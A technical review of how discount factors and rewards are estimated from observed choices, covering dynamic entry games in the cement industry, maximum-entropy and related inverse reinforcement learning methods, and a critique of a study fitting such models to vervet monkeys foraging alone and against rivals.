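In their model, each firm either stays out of a regional market or operates at one of five capacity levels. They estimated the firms' current profits from prices, quantities and costs, assuming that each firm chose its output given its own capacity and the other firms' output. This gave them the effect of rivals on current profit, which corresponds to c in the two-firm game. They then used the firms' entry and investment decisions to estimate γ, a fixed operating cost and 25 costs of switching between capacity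 levels.

They did this in two ways, first by estimating everything together and then by calculating the switching costs before the rest, which does not require γ. The table gives the estimated discount factors, with standard errors in brackets.

| Period | Estimated together | Switching costs first |
|---|---|---|
| 1980–1990 | 0.956 (0.084) | 0.999 (0.075) |
| 1991–1998 | 0.938 (0.162) | 0.946 (0.160) |

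The estimates are close to 0.9, the value Ryan assumed, but they are too imprecise to rule out much lower values. For the later period, a 95 per cent confidence interval around the estimate of 0.938 would reach down to about 0.62.

The estimate also depends on the method. *Identifying Dynamic Games with Switching Costs* (Sanches, Silva Junior and Srisuma, 2015), an earlier paper using the same data, estimated γ at 0.64 in both periods. A cement maker with γ = 0.64 would value profit ten years away at about 1 per cent of its face value, compared with 64 per cent for one with γ = 0.956. For 1980–1990, the two estimates differ by nearly four times the later paper's standard error, which therefore greatly understates the uncertainty.

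The analysis also assumes that every regional market was in the same equilibrium, and pooling markets in different equilibria can give the wrong rewards. Komarova and colleagues acknowledge that tests by other economists found strong evidence against pooling the data from 1980 to 1990, though some did not reject pooling for the later years. The finding that entry became more expensive after 1990 is less sensitive to the problem of estimating γ, because it also appears when the switching costs are calculated first.

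Hao and colleagues say that most studies of dynamic choice assume an annual discount factor between 0.9 and 0.99. Within this range, profit ten years away is worth between 35 and 90 per cent of its face value. They list five studies that estimated γ and found values below 0.9, and suggest that people and firms may be less patient than economists usually assume. The cement estimates neither support nor contradict this, since they range from well below the usual values to just above them.

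### Finding γ without assuming equilibrium

All these estimates assume that firms' beliefs about their rivals are correct. *Comment* (Aguirregabiria, 2008) shows that this assumption is not always necessary. It considers two firms that decide in each of two periods whether to operate, and that pay an entry cost if they did not operate in the period before. Each firm is rational, meaning that it maximises its expected profit given some belief about the other, and each knows that the other is rational, but neither has to know what the other will do.

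Unlike the level-k models, this approach does not specify how the simplest player behaves. It only rules out choices that no belief could justify.

The method relies on a variable that affects one firm's profit but not the other's, such as the distance to that firm's warehouse. If the rival's warehouse is far enough away, operating is almost never worthwhile for the rival, whatever it believes. The focal firm can work this out, so it expects no competition in either period, and the observer no longer has to know the focal firm's beliefs.

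The observer can then solve the focal firm's problem as if it were alone, and can infer the profit and entry cost in the second and final period from the firm's choices in that period. Suppose a firm already operating would earn 1 in the second period and a new one would earn −1 after paying to enter. With logistic shocks, having operated in the first period is then worth log(1 + e) − log(1 + 1/e) = 1 in the second. If operating in the first period brings an immediate loss of 1, the log-odds of operating are γ − 1. A firm that ignored the future would operate 27 per cent of the time. A firm that operates 48 per cent of the time has log-odds of about −0.1, so its γ is about 0.9.

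The observer also has to find the immediate loss of 1. Aguirregabiria finds it from the focal firm's choices in markets where its prospects are so poor that operating now would bring it almost no future benefit. Those choices depend only on current profit. He assumes profit is a linear function of the variables, so the observer can extend the result to ordinary markets.

The proof requires the variable to take arbitrarily extreme values, the distribution of the shocks to be known, and the second-period entry cost to be positive. The last condition is needed because, as with a lone firm, γ would not matter if entry were free. If the firms are rational but do not know this about each other, the data can give a lower bound on γ. A firm must put some weight on the future if it operates more often than current profit could explain, even if it expected no competition.

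Real markets rarely include enough extreme cases for this method. The rival also contributes little to the estimate of γ, because the useful markets are those where the focal firm is effectively alone. An experimenter who wanted the same information about a monkey could test it without a rival.

### When a rival's presence has its own cost

A nearby rival can affect a monkey's current reward through fear or fighting, whereas a firm does not usually experience either when a competitor opens. If this effect is the same whichever platform the monkey visits first, it cancels when the monkey compares its options, but otherwise the exclusion restriction fails.

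Suppose the rival in the opening example is sitting near one of the platforms at the start of the trial and moves away soon afterwards. Visiting that platform first costs the monkey 0.3. An observer who attributes the monkey's whole response to the risk of theft will get these results:

| Where the rival sits | Log-odds of starting with the corn | Inferred γ | Inferred value of the banana |
|---|---|---|---|
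| Away from both platforms | −0.12 | 0.90 | 5.0 |
| Near the corn | −0.42 | 0.93 | 6.5 |
| Near the banana | 0.18 | 0.84 | 3.5 |

If the rival sits near the corn, the monkey avoids the corn partly out of fear, and the observer mistakes that fear for concern about losing the banana. The monkey then seems more patient and fonder of bananas than it is. If the rival sits near the banana, the monkey seems less patient and less fond of bananas than it is.

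An experimenter could avoid this problem by keeping the rival in the same place and changing only its access to the food. For example, a mesh could separate the two monkeys in every trial, but in some trials it could have an opening that let the rival reach the second platform. The focal monkey would need practice to learn what the opening meant, and its choices before then would not show how much it valued the future.

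## Fitting reward and discounting to observed choices

Whatever the experiment, the observer ends up with a limited list of noisy choices. The usual way to estimate the reward weights w and the discount factor γ from such a list is to search for the values that make the recorded choices most likely:

1. Choose the features that the reward may depend on, such as the kind of food and the distance to it.
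2. Guess w and γ.
3. Solve the soft Bellman equation for the policy of an agent with those values.
4. Add up the logarithms of the probabilities that this policy gives to the recorded choices. The total is the log-likelihood.
5. Change w and γ in the direction that raises the log-likelihood, and go back to step 3 until it stops rising.

In the earlier example, the monkey can have a reward of 1 now or a reward of R one step later. Suppose it waits in 69 of 100 trials. If the observer guesses R = 2 and γ = 0.5, with σ = 1, the policy gives a 50 per cent probability of waiting, and the log-likelihood is −69.3. Raising γ to 0.9 raises the probability to 69 per cent and the log-likelihood to −61.9, the highest value possible for these trials.

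Choosing the features takes judgement. In *Modeling Behavioral Preferences of Cyber Adversaries Using Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Shinde and Doshi (2025) used logs from hacked computers to infer what the hackers wanted. They used six features, including the damage an action could do and whether it erased evidence. Their method would still produce weights for these six features if a hacker cared mainly about something else, such as money.

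### The maximum-entropy model

Work on fitting γ has mostly built on maximum-entropy IRL, which Ziebart and colleagues introduced in 2008. It assigns a probability to each trajectory τ, the sequence of states and actions in one trial. Let φ(s,a) be the features of action a in state s. Adding them up along a trajectory, with later ones discounted, gives

Φ(τ) = Σ γ^t φ(s_t,a_t)

Many probability distributions over trajectories have the same average Φ as the data. The method picks the one with the highest entropy, −Σ P(τ) log P(τ), because it assumes the least beyond those averages. To find it, attach multipliers w to the condition that the averages match and a multiplier μ to the condition that the probabilities add up to one. Setting the derivative with respect to each P(τ) to zero gives

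−log P(τ) − 1 + w·Φ(τ) + μ = 0

and therefore

P(τ) = exp(w·Φ(τ))/Z

where Z is the sum of exp(w·Φ(τ)) over all possible trajectories. The multipliers w act as reward weights, so w·Φ(τ) is the trajectory's total discounted reward. This version assumes that each action has a certain outcome.

The argument takes γ as given. To estimate γ as well, the observer maximises the average log-likelihood over both unknowns:

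L(w,γ) = (average of w·Φ(τ) over the recorded trajectories) − log Z

Writing r_t for the reward w·φ(s_t,a_t) at step t, the derivatives are

∂L/∂w = observed average of Φ − predicted average of Φ

∂L/∂γ = observed average of Σ tγ^(t−1) r_t − predicted average of Σ tγ^(t−1) r_t

Both derivatives compare the data with the model's predictions. If the recorded monkeys collect more bananas than the model predicts, the weight on bananas goes up. The derivative for γ does not include rewards at step 0. If the monkeys collect more reward at later steps than the model predicts, γ goes up. At a best fit with γ strictly between 0 and 1, both differences are zero.

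### Estimating the weights and the discount factor together

In *Estimation of Discount Factor in a Model-Based Inverse Reinforcement Learning Framework*, Giwa and Lee (2021) used these derivatives to estimate w and γ together. They tested the method on simulated agents with known discount factors. On a grid of 25 squares, the estimates of γ were generally within 0.02 of the true value when few squares had rewards and within 0.03 when many did. In a task where a weak car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill, they recovered discount factors of 0.55 and 0.95 exactly. In a 121-square world of coloured objects, the error was at most 0.02.

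These results are consistent with the proof that choices alone never determine γ, because the rewards in the grid were restricted to depend only on the square, not on the action. With 25 squares and five actions, a policy supplies up to 100 independent numbers, while the observer has to find at most 25 rewards and γ. The agents also behaved as the method assumes. Giwa and Lee warn that different combinations of reward and γ can have the same likelihood.

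Zheng corrected the way they calculated the predicted averages. The number of possible trajectories grows exponentially with their length, so programs usually calculate how often the agent would visit each state. Ziebart's original method adds up the visits over the whole trial. That total is not enough when the observer is estimating γ, because a visit at step 1 counts with weight γ and a visit at step 4 with weight γ⁴, or 0.9 and 0.66 if γ = 0.9. Zheng therefore keeps a separate probability for each step:

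P_{t+1}(s′) = Σ P_t(s) π(a|s) P(s′|s,a)

The sum runs over states and actions, and P_0 comes from where the recorded trials began.

### Many starting points, and a plot for γ

For a fixed γ, the log-likelihood is concave in w, because its second derivative is minus the variance of Φ under the model, and a variance is never negative. A search therefore can't get stuck at a local maximum that isn't global. Giwa and Lee stated without proof that the log-likelihood is also concave in w and γ together as long as no reward is negative. Zheng tried to prove this but could not.

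The waiting monkey shows that the statement is false. Both γ = 0.9 with R = 2 and γ = 0.6 with R = 3 give γR = 1.8 and fit the 69 per cent perfectly. Halfway between them, at γ = 0.75 with R = 2.5, γR is 1.875 and the fit is slightly worse, so the fit can't be a concave function of γ and R, because a concave function is never lower halfway between two of its highest points.

The result of a search can therefore depend on where it starts. Climbing in small steps in the steepest direction from γ = 0.5 leads to γ = 0.85 if R starts at 2, but to γ = 0.45 if R starts at 4. Both end points fit perfectly, so the observer would notice the problem only by trying several starting points.

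Those starting points have to be far apart. Zheng drew the starting value for γ from almost the whole range between 0 and 1, but drew the starting weight on food only from the range between 10 and 11. Every fitted food weight in the vervet study stayed between 10 and 11, so these searches provide little evidence about solutions with other weights.

A plot of the best log-likelihood at each γ is more informative. The observer finds the best w at each γ, as in Komarova and colleagues' search over γ for competing firms. This is easy because the log-likelihood has no false peaks when γ is fixed. The table shows how far the log-likelihood falls below its maximum for a monkey with γ = 0.9 and R = 2 whose choices exactly match the expected frequencies in 100 trials at each delay.

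| γ | One delay, R held at 2 | One delay, best R for each γ | Two delays, best R for each γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7.4 | 0 | 4.8 |
| 0.7 | 1.8 | 0 | 1.0 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An approximate 95 per cent confidence interval includes every γ whose best log-likelihood is within 1.92 of the maximum. With two delays, this interval runs from about 0.63 to 1. With one delay, the plot is flat, so the trials do not determine γ at all. An observer who fixed R at 2 would miss this, because the fit would then get worse as γ moved away from 0.9 in either direction.

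Zheng plotted the log-likelihood against γ while holding w at its fitted values. The plots revealed that the search had failed in two models of subordinate monkeys, stopping at a γ of about 0.58 although the log-likelihood was highest at 0.01. Because w was held fixed, the plots cannot show how much of the uncertainty about γ comes from not knowing w.

### Two likelihoods that disagree about γ

The log-likelihood in step 4 sums the log-probabilities that the policy gives to the agent's choices, whereas the maximum-entropy formula gives a probability to the whole trajectory. Zheng shows that the two generally differ when γ is below 1, though researchers sometimes use them interchangeably.

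In Zheng's example, an agent starts in state 1 and takes two steps. From state 1 or 2 it can go to state 3, which brings a reward of 1 and ends the task, or to the other state, which brings nothing. With γ = 0.1 and σ = 1, the probabilities are:

| Trajectory | Discounted reward | Maximum-entropy formula | Product of choice probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight to state 3 | 1 | 0.564 | 0.705 |
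| To state 2, then state 3 | 0.1 | 0.229 | 0.208 |
| To state 2, then back to state 1 | 0 | 0.207 | 0.087 |

The difference comes from how each model treats an agent that has reached state 2. In the product of choice probabilities, the agent discounts from the present moment. State 3 is one move away and worth 1, so the agent goes there 70 per cent of the time, as it did from state 1. In the maximum-entropy formula, the agent always discounts from the start of the trial. The same reward is worth only 0.1, so the agent goes to state 3 just over half the time.

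The formula in effect describes an agent that discounts by γ but also gets noisier, with a temperature that is multiplied by 1/γ at every step. Here σ rises from 1 to 10. γ then measures both how little the agent cares about later rewards and how quickly its choices become random. Zheng interprets the formula differently, as coming from a likelihood that weights the choice at step t by γ^t and is rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one.

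An observer who uses the wrong likelihood may not notice the mistake. Suppose the agent behaves as in the last column, with a reward of 1 and γ = 0.1. The maximum-entropy formula fits all three frequencies perfectly with a reward of 2.1 and γ = 0.42, so the observer would conclude that the agent was much more patient than it is.

The choice of model matters less when γ is close to 1. By the fifth choice, the temperature implied by the maximum-entropy formula has risen by 8 per cent if γ = 0.98, but almost ninefold if γ = 0.58. For an animal that decides afresh at each platform, the product of choice probabilities is the better model, because γ then measures only discounting. Zheng combined the two models, using the derivatives of the maximum-entropy formula but calculating the predicted visits from a policy that stays fixed throughout the trial. Zheng acknowledged that this makes the predicted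 visits approximate.

### Solving the whole problem or estimating choices first

Full-solution methods solve the agent's whole decision problem for every guess. The economists' version is Rust's nested fixed point algorithm. Its counterpart in machine learning is maximum causal entropy IRL, a later form of the maximum-entropy method, one that uses the product of choice probabilities. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Explicit Policy Estimates* (Sanghvi, Usami and colleagues, 2021) proves that the two are equivalent when the reward is a weighted sum of features.

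Hotz and Miller introduced a cheaper two-step method in 1993. The observer first counts how often the agent takes each action in each state. From these frequencies, the observer calculates F(s,a), the discounted features the agent can expect if it takes action a and then continues as it usually does, and E(s,a), the discounted preference shocks it can expect. With σ = 1, the choice probabilities are then

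π(a|s) ∝ exp(w·F(s,a) + E(s,a))

Only w is unknown, and any statistics program can estimate it. F and E depend on γ, so the observer has to recalculate them for each γ on the plot, but not for each w.

This makes the estimates less accurate. If the observer has seen a monkey in some state only three times, the estimated choice frequencies there may be far from the truth, and the errors affect the estimated value of every earlier action that leads to that state. A refinement called nested pseudo-likelihood uses the fitted model to calculate new choice probabilities, replaces the counted frequencies with them, and repeats the fit. Rawat and Rust explain that if this process converges, it gives the same estimates as a full-solution method.

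Sanghvi and colleagues compared the three methods in simulations. In a grid where three features described every square, the full-solution method did well with few recorded trajectories. The other two did poorly because each trajectory gave information about the features in general, but about the choice probabilities only in the squares it passed through. When every state had its own feature, all three methods needed about 400 trajectories. With enough data they were equally accurate, but the full-solution method was much slower. On a grid of 4,096 squares, it took almost three hours to train, compared with under six minutes for nested pseudo-likelihood and under two minutes for the two-step method.

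None of these simulations estimated γ, but they suggest that a full-solution method is the better choice for the vervets. Zheng's models have at most 240 states, so they can be solved quickly, and there are few trials with a rival.

### What a prior adds

Bayesian IRL combines the likelihood with a prior, which describes the observer's beliefs about the reward before seeing the data. This gives a posterior distribution over rewards, which shows how uncertain the observer should still be. Many programs report only the most probable reward. Shinde and Doshi did this for the hackers and, because nobody knew the hackers' true preferences, checked whether a different IRL method gave similar answers. Agreement would support the calculations, but it wouldn't test assumptions that both methods share, such as the list of features.

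When the data do not determine γ, the estimate depends on the prior. Suppose the observer has unlimited trials of the waiting monkey at a single delay, and so knows that γR = 1.8. With a uniform prior over γ from 0 to 1 and R from 0 to 10, the posterior median for γ is 0.42. If R could be at most 4, the median is 0.67. The true value is 0.9, and more trials at that delay would not bring either estimate closer to it. The full posterior shows the uncertainty that the median leaves out. In the first case, its 95 per cent interval runs from 0.19 to 0.96.

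### Estimating the rival first

When there is a rival, the observer usually estimates the rival's policy first and holds it fixed while fitting w and γ, so any error in that estimate carries over into the fitted γ.

The usual standard errors leave out the error in estimating the rival's behaviour. For example, the monkey's effective discount factor of 0.6 might have a standard error of 0.05, with a rival that steals with probability h = 1/3 per step. If the observer treats h as known, the standard error of γ is 0.05 ÷ (2/3) = 0.075. If the observer estimates h from only 30 steps of watching the rival, sampling error in h raises that to about 0.14. In a more complicated model, the observer can resample the recorded trials at random many times and repeat both stages on each sample. The spread of the resulting estimates then includes both sources of error.

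Nested pseudo-likelihood is still sensitive to small errors in the estimate of how often the rival steals, because they directly change the agent's expected reward. It can tolerate small errors in the estimate of the agent's own policy, because the agent is already choosing as well as it can and a slight change in its policy hardly affects that reward.

Besides sampling error, the observer's choice of a model for the rival can also affect the estimate. Zheng tried both counting and level-k reasoning, and the fitted γ for dominant monkeys ranged from 0.82 to 0.99 depending on the model.

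A rival also makes outcomes uncertain. The standard adjustment to the maximum-entropy formula multiplies exp(w·Φ(τ)) by the probability of the chance events in the trajectory, but this treats chance events as something the agent can partly choose. The monkey with γ = 0.9 and R = 2, whose rival steals the delayed reward with probability 1/3, should wait in 55 per cent of trials and find the food still there in two thirds of them. The adjusted formula predicts that it waits in 62 per cent of trials and that the food survives 92 per cent of the waits. An observer who knew the rewards and h, and fitted this formula to real trials, would account for the missing food by lowering γ to 0.49.

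Zheng used the adjusted formula for the trials with a rival, so the discount factors fitted to them could be distorted in the same way. Zheng had first calculated the predicted averages from visits, but the search sometimes moved in the wrong direction. This is probably because the visits come from a policy that cannot control chance events, while the likelihood that the search was trying to raise belongs to a different model. In the example, matching the observed rewards to those predicted from visits would give the correct γ of 0.9. The product of choice probabilities also avoids the distortion, because it includes the monkey's choices but not the rival's thefts.

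### Fixing the temperature

Choices determine the rewards only relative to the temperature σ, so observers usually set σ to 1 and estimate all the weights. If the true σ is 2, every fitted reward is half its true size, but the estimate of γ is unaffected.

A wrong σ does affect the estimate of γ if something else fixes the size of the rewards. Suppose the monkey has γ = 0.9 and σ = 2, and the observer knows that the two rewards are worth 1 and 2. The monkey's log-odds of waiting are (1.8 − 1)/2 = 0.4. An observer who sets σ to 1 solves 2γ − 1 = 0.4 and gets γ = 0.7. If the true σ is 0.5, the same calculation gives γ = 1.3, which is impossible. Assuming too little noise moves the estimate towards 0.5, the value at which the monkey would be indifferent, and assuming too much moves it away.

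A prior, a penalty on large weights, or a search that stops before the weights have moved far can also fix the size of the rewards. Zheng set σ to 1 and left the weights free, which should be harmless. But the food weights stayed close to their starting values, so the starting range may have strongly influenced the scale and therefore affected γ.

Noise is a particular problem when comparing trials with and without a rival, because a monkey distracted by a rival may choose more erratically. If its σ rises from 1 to 2 but the observer still uses σ = 1 and the reward values from the solitary trials, its γ will seem to fall from 0.9 to 0.7 even if there is no risk of theft. An experimenter could measure σ separately by offering two foods at the same time, with the rival present, and letting the monkey take only one. Neither food is delayed, so γ doesn't affect that choice.

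## Vervet monkeys foraging alone and against a rival

Zheng used these methods on wild vervet monkeys and inferred a discount factor close to 1 for monkeys foraging alone. For monkeys facing a rival, the inferred factor was about 0.86 for dominant monkeys and about 0.65 for subordinate ones. The pattern suggests that rank changes how much a monkey values the future, but the fitting method and gaps in the model could also have produced it.

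### The field experiments

The data come from *Think Fast!*, for which anthropologists ran more than 1,000 trials at Lake Nabugabo in early 2019. They set five platforms in a pentagon, 5 metres apart, with three corn kernels on each of four platforms and half a banana on the fifth. The banana was in a transparent box with a small hole, and monkeys took 1 to 69 seconds to get it out, with an average of 6.7 seconds. The researchers tried to keep the banana off the platform nearest to any monkey, so that going to it first usually meant passing up closer corn.

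The table shows the routes in 818 trials where the banana was two platforms away from the monkey's nearest one.

| Route | Alone at the start | With a competitor |
|---|---|---|
| Banana first | 22% | 56% |
| One platform of corn, then the banana | 12% | 16% |
| Around the pentagon from the nearest platform | 66% | 28% |

These percentages imply about 323 trials with the banana first, but elsewhere the paper reports 22 per cent of 1,028 trials, or about 226. The two counts may leave out different trials.

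The table probably also overstates the effect of competition. It shows the odds of starting with the banana as 4.5 times as high when a competitor was present. In statistical models that accounted for each monkey's identity, rank and skill with the box, the odds were 1.7 times as high for adult males and 1.4 times as high for females and subadults, and neither ratio was clearly different from 1. Much of the difference in the table may therefore come from which monkeys took part in each kind of trial.

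Females and subadults ranked below every adult male, and they adjusted their routes to how soon a dominant monkey could arrive. If a dominant monkey was 26 to 50 metres away, they were more likely to rush for the banana than if none was within 100 metres. If it was 51 to 75 metres away, those that started with corn were more likely to go to the banana next. They also rushed more often when they were still slow at opening the food, which makes sense because a slow monkey gives a rival more time to arrive.

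Monkeys that rushed lost the banana in 2.2 per cent of trials, compared with 7.7 per cent for those that took the shortest route. If a banana is worth as much as 20 platforms of corn, this difference is worth about one platform. The real benefit of rushing was probably larger, since monkeys tended to rush when the danger was greatest.

An earlier experiment on the same kind of array had similar results. In *Foraging vervet monkeys optimize travel distance when alone*, Teichroeb and Aguado (2016) made one or two platforms six times as rewarding as the others. Lone monkeys usually still visited the platforms in order of distance, while competing monkeys went to the rich ones first. When there were two rich platforms, even lone monkeys gave them more priority.

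However, monkeys do not always choose the best food when they are competing. In *Playing it safe?*, Kumpan, Rothman and colleagues (2019) put plain popcorn on some platforms and popcorn with added salt or oil on others. Lone monkeys favoured the more nutritious popcorn more strongly than competing monkeys did. Kumpan and colleagues suggest that slightly better popcorn is not worth the risk of attack.

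*Challenging the contest vs. scramble dichotomy in social competition* also found signs of caution. In that experiment, the nearest platform had corn, the middle one had corn and a quarter of a banana, and the farthest had a quarter of a banana. The banana was not in a box, so monkeys could grab a piece in under two seconds. Neither rank nor the presence of a dominant monkey within 25 metres significantly affected where the seven focal monkeys started. But monkeys that had met dominants in a larger share of their trials more often settled for the corn on the nearest platform. The alpha male started at the middle platform in 92 per cent of his trials, while the monkey that faced the most competition did so in 50 per cent. The researchers interpret settling for corn as a way to avoid fights over the best food.

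If competition only lowered γ, monkeys facing more competition should have started with the best food more often in all four experiments. In the last two they started with it less often, which suggests that they were weighing the danger from other monkeys as well as the delay.

### A model of monkeys foraging alone

Zheng's model of a lone monkey has 80 states: five positions for the monkey, each with 16 combinations of platforms that may still have food. A move to a platform brings the reward

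r = w₁ × food − w₂ × distance

The food feature is 1 for the banana, 0.05 for corn and 0 for an empty platform. The distance is 5 metres to a neighbouring platform and 8.09 metres to any other. Staying put carries a fixed penalty, because no lone monkey in the data stayed put.

The value of 0.05 for corn is based on preference tests in which, according to Zheng, monkeys preferred the banana by a factor of 20. According to the paper on the 2025 experiment, monkeys chose half a banana unless the alternative was about 40 kernels or more. At three kernels per platform, the banana would be worth about 13 platforms of corn. Using 13 instead of 20 would make little difference to the results below.

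Each move counts as one step of discounting, whether the monkey walks to the next platform or spends a minute getting the banana out. γ therefore measures patience per platform, and a high value does not imply patience over long periods. If each visit takes ten seconds, a monkey with γ = 0.98 would value food an hour away at less than 0.1 per cent of its full value.

The model leaves out the monkey's first choice because the data include too little information about where the monkey came from. Zheng considered adding a starting point equally far from all five platforms. The best plan for any γ below 1 would then be to begin with the banana, but only 15 per cent of the trials began there. This is unsurprising, since the experimenters had deliberately placed the banana away from the nearest monkey.

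Leaving out the first choice, between corn nearby and a banana farther away, removes the decision that reveals the most about patience. The field researchers also based their comparison of monkeys with and without competitors on that decision.

Zheng kept the 753 complete trials out of 782 solitary ones, and used 80 per cent for fitting and 20 per cent for testing. The table gives separate fits for each starting position, with σ = 1. The last two columns come from a random search, which tried 60 sets of parameters and kept the best.

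| Start | Food weight | Distance weight | γ | Test log-likelihood | γ, random search | Test log-likelihood, random search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next to the banana | 10.62 | 0.89 | 0.99 | −2.52 | 0.97 | −2.55 |
| Two platforms away | 10.67 | 0.69 | 0.98 | −2.57 | 0.96 | −2.75 |
| At the banana | 10.66 | 0.79 | 0.99 | −3.43 | 0.97 | −3.50 |

Random search did nearly as well as following the gradient, so a fairly wide range of parameters must fit about equally well. A single fit to all the trials gave γ = 0.986 and slightly lower test scores. Random search did much worse on that task, but it had only 20 tries.

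The test scores are averages per trial. Guessing the order of the four remaining platforms at random has a 1 in 24 chance of being right, a log-likelihood of −3.18. For the first two starting positions, the model typically gives the monkey's actual route nearly twice that probability. For trials that began at the banana, it does worse than guessing. The comparison slightly favours guessing, because the random orders already exclude returns to an empty platform, which the monkeys never make.

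The fitted weights also imply that the monkeys would have been better off skipping the corn. For a monkey that starts next to the banana, walking to a neighbouring corn platform gives a reward of 0.05 × 10.62 − 5 × 0.89 = −3.9. Zheng found this surprising and suggested that the monkeys might care only about the banana, or might eat the corn to keep it from others who are watching.

Zheng also pointed out that monkeys in the model cannot leave, which seems the most likely explanation. A trial in the model ends only when every platform is empty, and the model penalises staying put, so the monkey has to keep walking even if it gains nothing from the corn. Some real monkeys did give up before the end. Those trials could have shown when corn was not worth the walk, but they were among the 29 that Zheng removed as incomplete.

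### Why lone monkeys seem so patient

A monkey on a corn platform next to the banana can go around the pentagon in either direction. It reaches the banana on its first move one way and on its fourth move the other way. The two routes are equally long and include the same food, so the log-odds of going to the banana first are roughly

0.95 w₁ (1 − γ³)

where 0.95 is the difference between the food features of the banana and the corn. In Zheng's fitted model, the monkey goes towards the banana with probability 0.56 and the other way with probability 0.43, which gives log-odds of 0.28. If w₁ = 10.6, γ must be about 0.99. But if w₁ = 1, the same choices imply γ = 0.89, and if w₁ = 50, they imply γ = 0.998.

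Trials that start two platforms from the banana do little to distinguish w₁ from γ. In these trials, the log-odds of taking the shorter way to the banana are about 0.95 w₁ (γ − γ²), which is 0.09 for all three pairs of values. The monkey's other choices, such as whether to cut across the pentagon, depend mostly on distance. The food weight barely moved from its arbitrary starting range, which may largely explain why the estimate of γ was so close to 1.

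A monkey that never planned ahead could also appear very patient. Suppose it always walks to the nearest platform that still has food, whatever the food is. From a platform next to the banana, it goes each way half the time, so the log-odds are 0. In a model where the monkey strongly prefers bananas, this indifference is possible only if γ = 1, which means that the monkey does not mind waiting for a banana.

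This is a realistic possibility, because always going to the nearest platform gives the shortest route around a pentagon. *Vervet monkey (Chlorocebus pygerythrus) behavior in a multi-destination route* reports that vervets took the shortest route 91 per cent of the time on a pentagon with the same spacing. On a Z-shaped array, where the nearest-platform rule does not give the shortest route, they took the shortest route only 26 per cent of the time.

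Trials that begin at the banana provide even less information about patience, because only corn is left and the two directions are equivalent. The estimate of 0.99 for those trials is also the highest value Zheng considered.

### Adding a rival to the model

With a rival, the state also includes the rival's position, which brings the number of states to 240. Both monkeys begin on a platform. If they arrive at the same platform together, the dominant monkey gets the food and the subordinate gets nothing. Staying put has a reward of 0 instead of a penalty, because monkeys sometimes waited to see what the other would do.

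Zheng treated the rival as part of the environment and modelled its behaviour in two ways. The first was to count how often monkeys of each rank moved between platforms. For example, dominants on a corn platform next to the banana moved to the banana 50 per cent of the time, and subordinates 4 per cent. These frequencies depend on where the rival is but not on where the focal monkey is.

The second was level-k reasoning, in which each monkey responds to a rival that reasons one level below it. A level-0 monkey stayed at or moved to a platform with food 90 per cent of the time, and otherwise went to an empty one.

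Of the 299 trials with one competitor, 126 remained after excluding those in which the two monkeys were not both on platforms at the start or the recorded sequence was too short. Zheng used each trial twice, once with the dominant as the focal monkey and once with the subordinate. For each rank, Zheng used 93 trials for fitting and 33 for testing.

| Focal monkey | Rival's policy | Food weight | Distance weight | γ | Test log-likelihood |
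|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dominant | Counted | 10.24 | 0.31 | 0.817 | −7.18 |
| Dominant | Level 0 | 10.24 | 0.34 | 0.855 | −6.88 |
| Dominant | Level 1 | 10.24 | 0.34 | 0.990 | −7.34 |
| Subordinate | Counted | 10.10 | 0.69 | 0.575 | −7.19 |
| Subordinate | Level 0 | 10.10 | 0.69 | 0.576 | −8.00 |
| Subordinate | Level 1 | 10.10 | 0.65 | 0.654 | −6.39 |

Zheng selected the model with the best test score for each rank and compared the two, which gives γ = 0.855 for dominants and 0.654 for subordinates. On this reading, a subordinate focuses on immediate rewards because it expects to lose later ones, and it reasons one level deeper than a dominant, which has less need to.

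The test scores are weak evidence for choosing between these models. There were only 33 test trials, and the likelihood includes the rival's moves as well as the focal monkey's. A model can therefore score higher by predicting the rival better, without estimating the focal monkey's preferences any more accurately.

The estimates of γ depend heavily on the choice of model, and for subordinates they vary even more than the table shows. The likelihood peaked at a γ of about 0.65 for the level-2 subordinate model, but at 0.01 for the two models in which the search had failed.

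Zheng could not explain why γ was higher for monkeys that reasoned at a higher level, since being more rational is not the same as being more patient. One suggestion was that the temperature σ should fall as the level rises, instead of staying at 1.

### Does rank change patience?

Zheng suggests that γ is lower in competition because a rival makes future food less certain. But the model already includes the chance that the rival takes the food. If that chance is modelled correctly, the fitted γ should be the same as for a lone monkey, unless competition changed the monkey's preferences.

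If the true γ were 0.98 for every monkey, the model would have to omit a further risk of losing food of 13 per cent per step for dominants and 33 per cent per step for subordinates to produce the two headline estimates. Focal monkeys failed to get the banana in only 7 per cent of all the field trials, though this figure includes solitary trials and trials in which they rushed to avoid losing it.

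The difference between ranks seems most likely to have arisen because the search stopped before it found the best food weight and because the model has no term for fear of the rival.

#### The unfinished search

If the model fit perfectly, the simulated monkeys would collect as much food as the real ones. In the test trials, they collected about 0.69 units more per trial than real dominants and between 0.83 and 0.88 more than real subordinates, where a banana counts as one unit.

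The search should have corrected this by lowering the food weight, but it changed the weight by only 0.02 times the surplus in each round and ran for 30 rounds. If the surplus was about 0.85 throughout, the weight would have fallen by only about 0.5. At that rate, a fall from 10 to 5 would have taken about 300 rounds.

γ could move much faster. One surplus banana on a monkey's second move would lower γ by at least 0.3 in a single round, while lowering the food weight by 0.02. So γ may have absorbed an error that really belonged to the food weight. The surplus was larger for subordinates, which would tend to push their γ lower.

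The food weights were similar for both ranks, which Zheng found reassuring because food should be worth the same whoever eats it. But the search could move the weights so little that they would have been similar in any case. The distance weights started below 0.1 and moved further than the food weights. They ended up twice as large for subordinates as for dominants, but a subordinate that keeps still near a dominant would look like one that dislikes walking.

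The surplus is odd because a monkey following the best subordinate model should rarely get a banana. In one example, with the dominant and subordinate on neighbouring corn platforms, the model predicts that the subordinate will go to the banana only 1 per cent of the time. The trajectory formula probably causes the contradiction, because it treats the rival's moves as partly under the focal monkey's control and so predicts too many trials in which the dominant leaves the banana alone.

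#### Fear of the dominant

A subordinate may avoid a banana because it fears the monkey nearby. The trajectory formula can then yield a low γ, wrongly suggesting impatience, because a low γ also makes later choices look more random.

Suppose a subordinate monkey could take an unguarded banana on its second move for a net reward of 6.6, or stay put for 0. It is afraid of a nearby dominant monkey and stays half the time. The table shows the probability of staying under the formula.

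| γ | Probability of staying |
|---|---|
| 0.98 | 0.15% |
| 0.58 | 2% |
| 0.01 | 48% |

A search over γ would therefore return a value near 0, which is also where the likelihood was highest for two of the three subordinate models. A penalty of 6.6 for approaching the dominant would fit the behaviour just as well with γ = 0.98. Dominants have less to fear, so leaving out this penalty would lower the estimates of γ mainly for subordinates.

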